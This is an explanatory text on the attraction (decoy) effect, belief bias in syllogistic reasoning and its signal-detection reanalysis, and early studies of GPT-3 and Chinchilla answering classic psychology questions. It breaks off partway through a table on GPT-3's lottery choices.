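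Shoppers might also treat the decoy as a sign of what other people buy. Someone who sees many shirts in one style and few in another in a shop could reasonably infer that the first style is in fashion. Mishra, Umesh and Stem (1993), in *Antecedents of the Attraction Effect*, tested this explanation with beer, cars and television sets, and found that it held. The strength of the effect also depended partly on how well people knew the product and how similar they thought the decoy and the target were. A shopper who infers popularity from the range on display violates regularity, but she has learned something relevant from the extra option, so calling her choice a bias is questionable.

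Another possibility is that people compare options in pairs. In their draft, Huber and colleagues compared the choice to a chess tournament with two brothers among the players. The older brother always beats the younger, so he benefits whenever the younger one knocks out an opponent who might have beaten him. The decoy may likewise eliminate the competitor before people compare it with the target.

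A simple version of this rule does not fit the results. In that version, a person compares a random pair, drops the loser and compares the winner with the remaining option. The target gains when the decoy first eliminates a competitor that would have beaten the target, and then loses to the target. The decoy wins when the competitor first eliminates the target and then loses to the decoy. These two sequences are equally likely, so the decoy's share should equal the target's gain. In the experiment, the target gained about 9 percentage points, while the decoy's share was about 2%. Huber and colleagues also described a milder version, in which a person compares every pair and picks the option with the most wins. This helps the target because it easily beats the decoy, while the competitor has no such easy win.

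Huber and colleagues suggested that the target also benefits from being easy to choose, since seeing that it is better than the decoy takes less thought than weighing price against quality. In 1989, the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson proposed a related idea, that people who are unsure of their preferences choose the option supported by the best reasons. Someone who picks a $1.80 beer with a quality of 50 over a $2.60 beer with a quality of 70 can point out that the cheaper beer is better than the decoy, even though neither of the two is objectively better than the other. Consistent with this, Simonson found that the effect tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their choices to others.

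More recent models combine several of these ideas. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, describe one in which a person's preference for an option is a weighted sum of its comparisons with the others. Comparisons between similar options get more weight. The target and the decoy are similar, so the target's favourable comparison with the decoy counts for more than its comparison with the competitor. The model takes attribute values as inputs, and in its original form it does not predict whether showing them as numbers or as pictures makes a difference.

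### The dispute of 2014

By 2014, the decoy effect was a standard example in marketing courses. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) pointed out that most of the evidence came from questions like the one about beer, which give every attribute as a number. In a shop, however, a customer looks at a television's picture and usually doesn't see a rating such as 7.3 for it. Researchers later wrote product questions for language models in the same numerical format.

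Frederick and colleagues ran 19 experiments in which people could see, taste or recognise at least one attribute of the options, and none produced a significant decoy effect. In one, participants tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid, and some also tasted a half-strength grape version. The weak version should have made the normal grape drink more popular, but the normal drink's share fell from 53% to 39%. For jelly beans, the decoy matched the target's colour but tasted of something like dirt or earwax. Other participants chose between an apple and an orange, with or without a spoiled piece of one of the fruits. Adding the spoiled piece changed the share of the fresh version of that fruit by no more than a percentage point.

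Frederick and colleagues then tested whether numbers were responsible by showing the same options in two formats. People chose between a 73% chance of $12 and a 28% chance of $33, and the decoy was a 28% chance of $30. When the chances were written as figures, the decoy raised the share choosing the $33 option from 21% to 37%. When the chances were shown as shaded parts of a wheel, the share was 34% without the decoy and 35% with it. The decoy effect therefore does occur with lotteries, although it was weak for them in 1982.

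In a similar experiment with televisions, the target was a $350 set, and the decoy cost $11 less but had a much worse picture. The target did not strictly dominate the decoy, because the decoy was cheaper, but the difference in quality made the choice between them easy. Adding the decoy raised the target's share from 33% to 57% when participants read quality ratings. When they saw sample images instead, the target's share fell from 53% to 35%, although the fall was not quite significant. Even without the decoy, more people chose the target with images than with ratings. The images must have conveyed something different about the quality of the sets, so the experiment varied the information itself as well as its format.

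Frederick and colleagues' explanation is that some of the comparisons behind the effect require numbers. Suppose three cars offer 25, 35 and 36 miles per gallon for $25,000, $35,000 and $42,000. Going from the first car to the second costs $1,000 for each extra mile per gallon, and going from the second to the third costs $7,000, so the second car looks like good value. People can't make this calculation when they compare flavours such as cherry and grape.

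Frederick and colleagues also failed to replicate several well-known results, including one about magazine subscriptions. In the original study of 59 business students, 72% of one group chose a combined print and web subscription when a print-only subscription was offered at the same price, against 43% of a second group who did not see the print-only offer. When Frederick and colleagues asked picnickers in Boston, 23% chose the combined subscription with the print-only decoy and 26% without it. In an online survey of about 2,000 people, the shares were 21% and 25%.

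Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, independently reached a similar conclusion. In 91 attempts covering 23 product classes, they obtained 11 reliable effects, significantly fewer than expected given the statistical power of their experiments. When the options differed in pictures or meaningful verbal descriptions, the effect appeared no more often than expected by chance. In one question, for example, people chose between Coca-Cola and Sprite, with a lesser-known cola as the decoy.

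Huber, Payne and Puto replied in the same year that the effect should not be expected everywhere. They named five conditions that inhibit it:

- people already have a strong preference between the target and the competitor;
- they do not notice that the target dominates the decoy;
- they differ in how much weight they give to each attribute;
- they strongly dislike the decoy;
- they like the decoy enough to choose it.

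They advised experimenters to use a target and a competitor that split people close to 50-50 before adding the decoy. Someone who strongly prefers one option will choose it with or without a decoy, so if nine people in ten prefer the same option, the decoy can influence few of them. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) see this as a limitation, because researchers had studied the effect only in people who were nearly indifferent between the options, and those results reveal little about choices in which people know what they want. Simonson also defended the effect. According to Louise Lee (2014), writing for Stanford's business school, he thought it still applied in current markets, with some caveats.

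The reply accounts for some of the failures. In the two subscription replications, 9% and 18% of people chose print alone when they could have had print and web for the same price. Many people therefore either missed the dominance or did not care about it. The only significant fall in the target's share among the 19 experiments, from 70% to 52%, was for bottled water, where the decoy was called "Duck Fart". A strong dislike of the decoy may well have spread to the target, which was also spring water.

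Uneven splits explain much less. Without a decoy, the target's share in the 19 experiments was always between 35% and 70%. The 1982 results also do not suggest that an even split is essential, since televisions had a 75–25 split and the largest average gain. An even split can also hide strong preferences. If half of the participants love cherry and half love grape, the shares are 50–50 but no one is undecided. To check for this, an experimenter would have to measure how strongly each person prefers one option.

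A failure to notice dominance cannot explain all the null results either. In five of the 19 experiments, no more than 2% of people picked the decoy, which suggests that they saw it was inferior. The target's share rose 5 percentage points in one of these, changed by at most 1 point in two, and fell in the other two. The inhibiting conditions may still be correct, but they cover so many cases that almost any failure could be attributed to one of them afterwards, so experimenters need to check them before people choose.

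### Comparing two opposite decoys

Many later experiments leave out the set without a decoy. Some participants choose among the target, the competitor and a decoy that the target dominates, while others get a decoy that the competitor dominates. The experimenter then checks whether people choose each option more often when it dominates the decoy. In the same comparison of the 1982 data, the $1.80 beer had a share of 63% when it dominated a range decoy, but only 25% when the $2.60 beer dominated one. The 38-point difference is the sum of the two gains over the baseline, 20 points for the $1.80 beer and 18 for the $2.60 beer, so this design gives a larger difference for the same number of people.

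Hasan and colleagues summarise the results of such a design as the target's relative share:

relative share = target choices / (target choices + competitor choices).

Each option is the target half the time, so a general preference for one of them cancels out. If 70% of people choose one beer whichever decoy is present, the target's share is 70% in one set and 30% in the other, for an average of 50%. A relative share above 50% indicates a decoy effect.

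The target's share relative to the competitor can rise without a violation of regularity. Suppose two options start at 50% each, and a decoy takes 16 percentage points from the competitor and none from the target. The target's relative share is now 50 out of 84, or 60%, although its actual share is still 50%. Something like this happened when Frederick and colleagues asked web users about televisions with numerical ratings. The target's actual share was 29% without the decoy and 28% with it, but because 16% of respondents picked the decoy, its relative share rose to 33%. Frederick and colleagues suspected that many of these respondents had clicked at random to return to the page they were reading. After a correction for random clicking, the target's share rose from 10% to 23%.

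Castillo makes the same distinction in general terms. Researchers have used the name "attraction effect" for two effects, one that violates regularity and one that violates a more demanding condition called the weak axiom of stochastic revealed preference. To test regularity, an experimenter still needs the set without a decoy.

### When a decoy hurts the target

Frederick and colleagues coined the term "repulsion effect" for cases like the grape drink, in which adding the decoy reduces the target's share. If many people choose the decoy, the target's share may fall simply because some people like the decoy, a similar option, better. To show repulsion, an experimenter needs a decoy that almost nobody chooses.

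Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, met this requirement in two experiments. In the first, people chose a logo for a start-up from two that differed only in typeface. The decoy had the target's typeface but badly spaced letters. Only 1.5% of the people who saw the decoy chose it, but adding it reduced the target's share from 55% to 46%. The second experiment used arrow signs, and the decoy was a sign with a distorted arrow and colours similar to the target's. Only 0.2% chose the decoy, and the target's share fell from 40% to 32%. In both experiments, adding the decoy raised the competitor's share, which violates regularity, but Huber, Payne and Puto had predicted that the target's share would rise.

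Brendl and colleagues also found strong decoy effects with other pictures. Participants saw photographs of a large and a small bottle of olive oil and read that larger bottles cost more. The decoy was the same size as one of the bottles but only partly filled. Adding a large decoy raised the full large bottle's share from 42.5% to 69.9%, and adding a small decoy raised the full small bottle's share from 57.5% to 80.1%. The effect remained when the researchers added price tags or moved the decoy away from its target. They also found it with seats at different distances from a stage and with printed photographs of different sizes and resolutions.

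Brendl and colleagues argue that people can perceive bottle size, distance and resolution as amounts, as they can with numbers, and that an inferior decoy makes the target's amount look larger or better. Colour and typeface are not amounts. Two logos in the same typeface look like members of one category, and a flaw in one may make people think less of both. This would account for the Kool-Aid and jelly bean results. It fits the probability wheel less well, because the shaded part of a wheel is also an amount, yet the decoy had no effect there. Brendl and colleagues allow for such exceptions, since they think amounts make the effect more likely but do not guarantee it.

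Other results also contradict a simple division between numbers and pictures. Aviz's *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (2016) reports good evidence for the effect in two experiments with scatterplots and an inconclusive result in a third. Biologists have found the effect in hummingbirds, honeybees and slime moulds, so it does not require written numbers. Conversely, in work that Hasan and colleagues review, people who chose between tasks with numerical ratings for difficulty and length showed a weak repulsion effect. *Factors that promote the repulsion effect in preferential choice* gives the more cautious summary that the attraction effect is frequent with numbers and typically weaker with pictures.

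The order of the options can also matter. In an earlier perceptual experiment that Hasan and colleagues discuss, the three options appeared side by side in all six possible orders. The effect was strong in three orders, all of which placed the target next to the decoy, and reversed in the two orders that placed the competitor between them. Other researchers had found that the layout of a table could make the effect appear or disappear, depending on whether it helped people compare the options one attribute at a time.

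Hasan and colleagues tested these factors together in an experiment with 2,293 people in the United States. The study was a registered report, so the journal accepted the plan before the researchers collected the data. Participants chose among products such as apartments, laptops and paper towels, with attributes shown either as numbers or as graphs, in two layouts and six orders. The decoy effect was robust across conditions. Its strength depended on the order of the options and on whether people saw numbers or graphs, but not on the layout.

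Few of these experiments involved real purchases, and real purchases were Frederick and colleagues' main concern. The effect occurs in at least one market. When researchers encouraged randomly chosen creators on an online subscription service to offer a decoy plan, adding the plan significantly increased sales. Subscribers compare plans on a screen with the prices in figures, so their choice resembles the 1982 beer question much more than it resembles tasting two drinks.

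## Belief bias in judging syllogisms

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion that relate three categories. Whether its conclusion follows from the premises is a question with a right answer, unlike which of two beers to choose. In 1928, Wilkins published a study of how the subject matter of syllogisms affects people's ability to judge them. Janis and Frick published one on attitudes towards conclusions and errors about validity in 1943, and Gorden published one on reasoning and attitudes towards Russia in 1953.

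Evans and colleagues listed eleven studies published by 1967 that claimed people judge arguments partly by their conclusions, and found fault with most of them. Some reported weak effects without testing them for statistical significance. Others used badly worded problems or ignored other influences on reasoning. In some, the same people rated the believability of the conclusions and the validity of the arguments in one session, so one judgment could have affected the other.

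### Conversion and atmosphere

In the late 1970s, Revlin and Leirer suggested that much of the apparent belief bias came from misread premises. People often convert a premise, reading "All A are B" as "All B are A". Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, give an argument that many people wrongly accept: all flowers have petals; all roses have petals; therefore all roses are flowers. Someone who converts the first premise to "everything with petals is a flower" can validly deduce the conclusion from the misread premise. Knowledge of the subject matter can also prevent conversion, since hardly anyone reads "All dogs are animals" as "All animals are dogs". Changing the subject matter can therefore change people's answers even if they never consider whether the conclusion is believable.

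Revlin and his co-workers controlled for conversion and found only a weak belief bias. Evans and colleagues thought the problems Revlin's group used had hidden most of the bias. One problem stated that no US governors belong to the Harem Club and that some Arabian sheikhs do. Revlin and Leirer counted "No Arabian sheikhs are US governors" as the believable answer and "Some Arabian sheikhs are not US governors" as the logical one. Both statements are true, so a student could choose the logical answer without overriding any belief. Most of the arguments were also valid, and a 1967 study by Kaufman and Goldstein had suggested that belief matters more when arguments are invalid.

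Atmosphere bias also favored the logical answers in these problems. Woodworth and Sells had proposed this bias in 1935 as a tendency to accept conclusions whose wording resembles that of the premises. For example, after one premise with "no" and another with "some", a conclusion of the form "Some … are not …" sounds right. People influenced by atmosphere would therefore have chosen the logical answer without reasoning logically.

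Evans and colleagues dealt with both problems by giving every argument one premise with "no" and one with "some". Converting such premises doesn't change their meaning. "No cigarettes are inexpensive" means the same as "No inexpensive things are cigarettes", and "Some addictive things are inexpensive" means the same as "Some inexpensive things are addictive". If conversion were the whole explanation, belief bias should disappear with these premises. Every conclusion had the form "Some … are not …", so the atmosphere effect would favour all of them equally.

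### The 1983 experiments

In the first experiment, 24 undergraduates at Plymouth Polytechnic judged four arguments each. The premises appeared in passages of about 80 words, written like newspaper articles on police dogs, aid to poor countries, smoking, and wealth and hard work. In the police dog passage, students read that no highly trained dogs are vicious and, a few lines later, that some police dogs are vicious. They had to judge whether it followed that some highly trained dogs are not police dogs. This conclusion does not follow, because every highly trained dog could be a police dog that is not vicious.

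A separate group of 32 people rated the conclusions from 1 (completely unbelievable) to 7 (completely believable). The four believable conclusions averaged 6.1 and the four unbelievable ones 3.1. The table shows the four versions of the smoking argument and the share of students who accepted each type of argument across all four topics.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
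| Valid | No cigarettes are inexpensive, but some addictive things are. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. **92%** | No addictive things are inexpensive, but some cigarettes are. So some cigarettes are not addictive. **46%** |
| Invalid | No addictive things are inexpensive, but some cigarettes are. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. **92%** | No cigarettes are inexpensive, but some addictive things are. So some cigarettes are not addictive. **8%** |

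If no cigarettes are inexpensive but some addictive things are, those inexpensive addictive things cannot be cigarettes, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The same premises do not prove that some cigarettes are not addictive, because every cigarette could be both addictive and expensive.

On average, students accepted 92% of the believable conclusions and 27% of the unbelievable ones, so the effect of belief was 65 percentage points. They accepted 69% of the valid arguments and 50% of the invalid ones, so the effect of logic was 19 points. Belief changed the acceptance rate by 84 points for invalid arguments and 46 points for valid ones, and the 38-point difference is the interaction between logic and belief. Each student judged only one argument of each type, so the four percentages represent 22, 11, 22 and 2 students.

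Students were right 92% of the time when logic and belief agreed, and 27% of the time when they conflicted. Revlin and his co-workers had reported a smaller gap, with 83% correct when the two agreed and more than 67% when they conflicted.

The second experiment, with 64 students, tested whether the procedure had caused the bias. The long passages might have distracted students from the premises, so one group of 16 saw only the premises. Having to justify their answers might have influenced the students, so another group gave no explanations and a third thought aloud while working. The fourth group repeated the original procedure. All four groups showed the bias, and answers did not differ significantly between groups.

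Evans and colleagues also changed the order of the terms. In the first experiment, all the valid conclusions had named the two categories in one order and all the invalid ones in the other, so people who simply preferred one order could have appeared to be reasoning logically. When valid and invalid arguments each used both orders, the order made no significant difference.

Students in the first two experiments could have done well just by matching phrases. In every valid argument, and in none of the invalid ones, "some" came before the same category in the premise and the conclusion, as in "some addictive things are inexpensive" and "some addictive things are not cigarettes". For the third experiment, Evans and colleagues added arguments with reworded premises, such as "No inexpensive things are cigarettes" and "Some inexpensive things are addictive", so that matching phrases would no longer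 work. The 32 students did equally well on the old and new forms. They also had stricter instructions, to answer "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed from the passage. The bias persisted, so it is unlikely that students had simply misunderstood the task.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 24 | 64 | 32 |
| Accepted: valid, believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
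| Accepted: valid, unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Accepted: invalid, believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Accepted: invalid, unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |
| Effect of belief, in points | 65 | 38.5 | 49.5 |
| Effect of logic, in points | 19 | 34.5 | 35.5 |
| Interaction, in points | 38 | 29 | 23 |

The effects of belief and logic were statistically significant in every experiment. The interaction between them was significant in the first two experiments and just short of significance in the third.

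### What students said about their answers

In the first experiment, 13 students rejected the valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion, and 8 of them mentioned irrelevant information when they explained why. Only 2 of the 11 students who accepted it mentioned irrelevant information. The students who rejected it may have relied on that information, or they may have decided first and found a justification afterwards.

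The students who thought aloud in the later experiments provided better evidence, because their remarks probably followed the order of their thoughts. Evans and colleagues sorted the recordings by whether students mentioned the premises before the conclusion, after it, or not at all. The last two columns of the table cover the arguments in which logic and belief conflict.

| What the student mentioned | Share of recordings | Followed belief: valid, unbelievable | Followed belief: invalid, believable |
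|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion only | 40% | 70% | 73% |
| Conclusion, then premises | 29% | 48% | 78% |
| Premises, then conclusion | 26% | 30% | 54% |

Students who began with the premises followed their beliefs least often, but they still accepted over half of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. In the third experiment, each student judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, and about half accepted the second, whether or not they had accepted the first. Evans and colleagues took this as evidence of a conflict between logic and belief within each person, rather than a division between logical and illogical people.

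### Theories of the interaction

People's preference for conclusions they believe is not surprising, so most theories have tried to explain why belief matters more when the argument is invalid. Evans and colleagues' first suggestion, selective scrutiny, is that people look at the conclusion first, accept it if they believe it, and check the argument only if they do not. This fits the first experiment, in which validity made no difference to believable conclusions. In the second and third, however, when the conclusion was believable, students accepted valid arguments 20 and 24 percentage points more often than invalid ones, so they must have done some checking. The recordings are also evidence against this account, because students went on from the conclusion to the premises in 31% of cases when the conclusion was unbelievable and 27% when it was believable, a difference too small to explain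 why belief matters more for invalid arguments.

In the misinterpreted necessity account, people reason first, accepting a conclusion that the premises prove and rejecting one that they contradict. If the conclusion is possible but not proved, people are unsure and fall back on belief. All the invalid conclusions in the 1983 experiments were possible but not proved, which would explain why belief had so much influence on them. But the account doesn't explain why people would use belief when an argument is valid, and belief changed the acceptance of valid arguments by 46, 24 and 38 points in the three experiments. Quayle and Ball proposed a related theory in 2000 that puts more weight on limited working memory, which could leave people unsure about valid arguments too.

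Evans and colleagues considered another explanation for the interaction. The believable conclusions were rated near the top of the scale, while the unbelievable ones were rated only about a point below its midpoint, so people may have been more tempted to accept the believable ones than to reject the unbelievable ones. If so, the size of the interaction depends partly on the choice of conclusions.

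According to Philip Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models, a person imagines a situation in which the premises are true and checks whether the conclusion is true in it. If it is, and she believes the conclusion, she stops there. If she finds the conclusion unbelievable, she looks for another situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

The invalid smoking arguments show how this could work. Suppose that no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive. A person might first imagine cheap, harmless cigarettes and expensive addictive drugs. In this situation some addictive things are not cigarettes, which she already believes, so she accepts the argument. If she had kept looking, she might have imagined a world where the only addictive things are expensive cigarettes, so that the premises are true but the conclusion is false. The other invalid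 argument concludes that some cigarettes are not addictive, and her disbelief makes her look for such a counterexample. A valid argument has no counterexample, so a full and correct search should end in acceptance whether or not she likes the conclusion. The many students who rejected valid but unbelievable conclusions must therefore have made mistakes or not finished the search.

In 2001, Evans and two co-workers combined parts of these theories in the selective processing model. In this account, people's default response is to accept a believable conclusion and reject an unbelievable one. If they reason further, they construct only one mental model, looking for one that confirms a believable conclusion or refutes an unbelievable one. An invalid argument of the 1983 type allows both kinds of mental model, so people can find the kind they look for. A valid argument allows only the confirming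 kind, so belief influences its acceptance mainly through the default response.

### Fast beliefs and slow logic

The selective processing model is one of several dual-process theories, which distinguish quick, automatic judgments from slow reasoning that uses working memory. In the usual version, people first answer from belief and may later correct that answer using logic. In support of this, Evans and Curtis-Holmes found in 2005 that making people answer quickly increased belief bias and reduced the effect of logic. In a rival version, both processes start together, so people notice when the two conflict.

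The theories predict that people will spend their time differently. *Belief–logic conflict resolution in syllogistic reasoning* (Stupple and Ball, 2008) tested these predictions with 48 undergraduates. A computer hid the two premises and the conclusion, and students clicked on each to read it. If the selective scrutiny theory is right, they should study the premises longer when the conclusion is unbelievable. If they reason first and use belief only when unsure, they should take longer over invalid arguments. If they reason and use belief at the same time, they should take longer whenever logic and belief conflict.

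Believability alone did not affect how long students spent on the premises. They spent longer on the premises of invalid arguments, as the reasoning-first theories predict, but this effect depended on belief. Conflict between logic and belief tended to increase the time. Stupple and Ball concluded that the two processes run in parallel. However, one of the two comparisons behind this conclusion was weak, because conflict reliably increased the time for valid arguments but the increase for invalid arguments was not statistically significant.

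*When fast logic meets slow belief* (2017) describes a more direct test in two experiments. People judged whether a conclusion was valid on half the trials and whether it was believable on the other half. If belief always comes first, logic should have little chance to interfere with judgments of believability. The results favoured the view that people process logic and belief in parallel. Thompson and colleagues (2018) likewise conclude that both belief-based and logical answers can come quickly, so speed is a poor way to tell them apart.

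### Response bias and reasoning accuracy

Nearly all these theories imply that people are better at distinguishing valid from invalid arguments when the conclusions are unbelievable. The evidence was the interaction between validity and belief. In the first 1983 experiment, people accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones by 38 percentage points when the conclusions were unbelievable, but accepted both equally often when the conclusions were believable. In 2010, Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit argued that it is a mistake to compare reasoning by subtracting acceptance rates, and that belief changes people's willingness to say "valid" without changing how well they reason.

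Their argument relies on signal detection theory, which separates the ability to distinguish two things from the tendency to give one answer. Each argument seems more or less strong to the person judging it, and valid arguments seem stronger on average. The person says "valid" whenever the apparent strength exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. In the simplest version, strength follows a bell curve with the same spread for valid and invalid arguments. The distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ and represents accuracy. If c is the criterion and the centre of the invalid curve is at zero, then

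share of valid arguments accepted = Φ(d′ − c)

share of invalid arguments accepted = Φ(−c)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Lowering the criterion raises both shares, but by different amounts. The table shows what happens to a person whose accuracy stays at d′ = 1.

| Criterion | Valid accepted | Invalid accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 31% | 7% | 24 points |
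| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 38 points |
| 0 | 84% | 50% | 34 points |
| −1 | 98% | 84% | 14 points |

Suppose this person uses a criterion of 0.5 for unbelievable conclusions and −1 for believable ones. An experimenter who subtracts the acceptance rate for invalid arguments from the rate for valid ones will find a difference of 38 points for unbelievable conclusions and 14 points for believable ones. The experimenter may conclude from this 24-point interaction that the person reasons better about unbelievable conclusions, even though she distinguishes valid from invalid arguments equally well in both cases.

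In Dube and colleagues' second experiment, people accepted 86% of valid and 61% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, a difference of 25 points. For unbelievable conclusions, the rates were 68% and 32%, a difference of 36 points. The corresponding d′ values are 0.80 and 0.94, which are proportionally much closer together.

In the 1983 data, the difference remains after the same conversion. In the second experiment, d′ is 0.7 for believable and 1.4 for unbelievable conclusions, and in the third it is 0.9 and 1.6. But these values come from the pooled answers of many students, and pooling can distort d′. Trippas and colleagues illustrate this with two people who both have a d′ of 1 but whose criteria are 1.5 and 0, as in the first and third rows of the table above. Together they accept 57% of valid and 28% of invalid arguments, which gives a d′ of only 0.76. If the students' criteria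 varied more for believable than for unbelievable conclusions, pooling would have lowered d′ more for the believable ones. Nobody can check this, because each student gave only one or two answers for each type of argument.

*The neural correlates of belief bias* (Rotello and Heit, 2014) raises a related objection to brain-imaging studies. Researchers had compared accuracy when logic and belief agree with accuracy when they conflict, and attributed the gap to competition between two reasoning systems. But the gap is just the effect of belief calculated another way, and the two are always equal when the four types of argument are equally common. In the first 1983 experiment, accuracy was 92% when logic and belief agreed and 27% when they conflicted, and both the gap and the effect of belief were 65 points.

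This kind of accuracy gap can appear even when beliefs play no part. Dube and colleagues gave two groups the same abstract syllogisms, which had no believable or unbelievable content. Half of the syllogisms were valid, but they told one group that 85% were valid and the other that 15% were. Rotello and Heit treated the first group's answers as if they were about believable conclusions and the second group's as if they were about unbelievable ones. Scored this way, accuracy was 74% when "logic and belief" agreed and 44% when they conflicted.

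### The reply and the meta-analysis

Whether subtraction is a mistake depends on how acceptance rates change when people become more willing to say "valid". Subtraction would be correct if people sometimes detected whether an argument was valid and otherwise guessed. Suppose someone detects the answer 30% of the time, for valid and invalid arguments alike. If she guesses "valid" half the time, she accepts 65% of valid and 35% of invalid arguments. If she guesses "valid" 90% of the time, she accepts 93% and 63%, so the difference is still 30 points. On a graph of one acceptance rate against the other, all pairs produced this way lie on a straight line, whereas signal detection theory predicts a curve.

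Dube and colleagues tested which was right by asking people how confident they were in each answer. An experimenter can count an argument as accepted only if the person was very sure it was valid, then also if she was fairly sure, and so on, which gives a series of acceptance rates from strict to lenient. These rates formed a curve, and in the second experiment the points for believable and unbelievable conclusions lay on the same curve, which meant that belief had changed how readily people accepted arguments without changing their accuracy.

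Klauer and Kellen replied in 2011 that the relationship is straight for plain "valid" or "invalid" answers, which most researchers had collected. They reanalysed older data and Dube and colleagues' data with a model based on detection and guessing, which Klauer and two co-workers had introduced in 2000. It fitted the older data significantly better than the signal detection model did, and Dube and colleagues' data somewhat better. Klauer and Kellen found the new results compatible with misinterpreted necessity and concluded that belief bias is more than a response bias. Dube and colleagues rejected this in a further reply. Curved confidence data do not by themselves rule out guessing, because a suitable model can allow for how people use a confidence scale. Trippas and colleagues note that such a model describes the data much as signal detection theory does.

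Trippas and colleagues then analysed the individual answers of 993 people in 22 studies that had collected confidence ratings. Their model allowed for differences between people, studies and forms of argument, which avoids the distortion from pooling. On a scale similar to d′, average accuracy was 0.62 for believable conclusions (plausible range 0.46 to 0.78) and 0.67 for unbelievable ones (0.52 to 0.83). These ranges overlap almost completely, which suggests that belief had little or no effect on accuracy on average.

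Dube and colleagues had argued that the spread of apparent strength is larger for valid arguments than for invalid ones. If so, d′ would be misleading and researchers would need confidence ratings. In their meta-analysis, Trippas and colleagues found nearly equal spreads. When they deliberately pooled the answers within each study, the spread for valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions appeared to be 21% larger than for invalid ones, so the earlier finding may have come from pooling. Researchers can therefore estimate accuracy from plain "valid" and "invalid" answers, including those in older data, if they allow for differences between people and arguments.

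An average near zero can hide opposite effects in different people. In one of the 22 studies, 182 people had also taken the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems with tempting wrong answers. One asks how long 5 workers need to make 5 widgets if 100 workers make 100 widgets in 100 days. The answer is 100 days, though "five days" comes to mind easily. Among the 111 people who solved at least one problem, d′ was 1.38 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.91 for believable ones. Among the 71 who solved none, it was 0.49 and 0.55 respectively. The first group's results fit the mental model theory, which holds that people search for counterexamples when they disbelieve a conclusion. Difficulty also matters, as Trippas, Handley and Verde found in *The SDT model of belief bias*, where believability affected accuracy for complex syllogisms but not for simple ones.

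Even when believability leaves accuracy unchanged, its effect on people's judgments is unclear. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), in *Belief bias is response bias*, concluded that believability shifts the criterion for accepting an argument, whether the same people or separate groups judge the believable and unbelievable conclusions. Trippas and colleagues are more cautious. A believable conclusion might make people more lenient, or it might make valid and invalid arguments seem stronger by the same amount without moving the criterion. Both would produce the same acceptance rates.

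## The first psychology experiments given to language models in 2022

In June 2022, *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz) gave a language model questions from well-known psychology experiments, including Kahneman and Tversky's lotteries, and treated its answers like those of a human participant. A journal version followed in February 2023. The model, OpenAI's GPT-3, has 175 billion weights and had learned from hundreds of billions of words. In July 2022, *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning* (Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues) tested whether belief affects logical judgments in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. Its questions included syllogisms like those of Evans and colleagues.

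### Famous questions given to GPT-3

Binz and Schulz began by giving GPT-3 twelve classic questions, worded much as psychologists had written them. Where a question offered only the right answer and the usual wrong one, they added a third option that few people would choose. They set the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to zero, so that the same prompt always produced the same answer. GPT-3 answered six questions correctly and made common human mistakes on the other six.

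One of the mistakes was on the Linda problem, which describes an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Like most people, GPT-3 rated her as more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. GPT-3 did better than most people on another question, which shows four cards, A, K, 4 and 7, and asks which could disprove the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people turn over A and 4, but GPT-3 gave the correct answer, A and 7.

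These results are hard to interpret because textbooks and websites often print such questions together with the right answer and the usual mistake. A model trained on that text could reproduce either, so a correct answer is weak evidence that it can reason, and a human-like mistake is weak evidence that it has the bias. Stella, Hills and Kenett (2023) repeated this caveat in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-like models*, a letter to the journal that published the GPT-3 study.

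Binz and Schulz therefore altered some of the questions. When they listed the same cards as 4, 7, A and K, GPT-3 chose A and K. The order makes no difference to the logic, so GPT-3 probably had not worked the problem out when it answered correctly earlier. They also changed a question about a taxi accident in a city where 85% of cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness who is right 80% of the time says that the cab was blue. GPT-3 had put the probability of a blue cab at 0.4, close to the correct 0.41. When they asked instead for the probability that the cab was black, it answered 0.2, equal to the witness's error rate.

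A third alteration is less informative. In the original puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Binz and Schulz changed the second statement so that the bat costs $1.00 more than the "bat", and GPT-3 still gave the popular wrong answer of $0.10 for the ball. A person might do the same after taking the second "bat" for a misprint.

### Lotteries and the certainty effect

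To rely less on famous questions, Binz and Schulz also used a program to generate prompts. They gave GPT-3 more than 13,000 choices between gambles from a published collection and measured how much expected payout it lost by choosing the option with the lower average. Only Davinci, the largest of the four versions they tried, did better than chance, but it did slightly worse than people. Every cautious choice counts as a loss under this measure, although caution is consistent with expected utility theory.

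They then tested for six of the effects Kahneman and Tversky had described. They recorded the probability the model gave to each option instead of collecting repeated answers, and they swapped the order of the options to balance out any preference for position. The journal version, *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2023), reported three of the six: a certainty effect, a framing effect (different choices when the same outcomes appear as gains or as losses) and a tendency to give too much weight to small probabilities.

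The probabilities in their appendix support the certainty effect less than this summary suggests. The table lists them beside the shares of people who chose the riskier option in 1979. The prompts for GPT-3 used the same amounts, but in dollars.

| Choice | GPT-3's probability of the riskier option | People choosing it in 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 for certain, or a 33% chance of 2,500 and a 66% chance of 2,400 | 20% | 18% |
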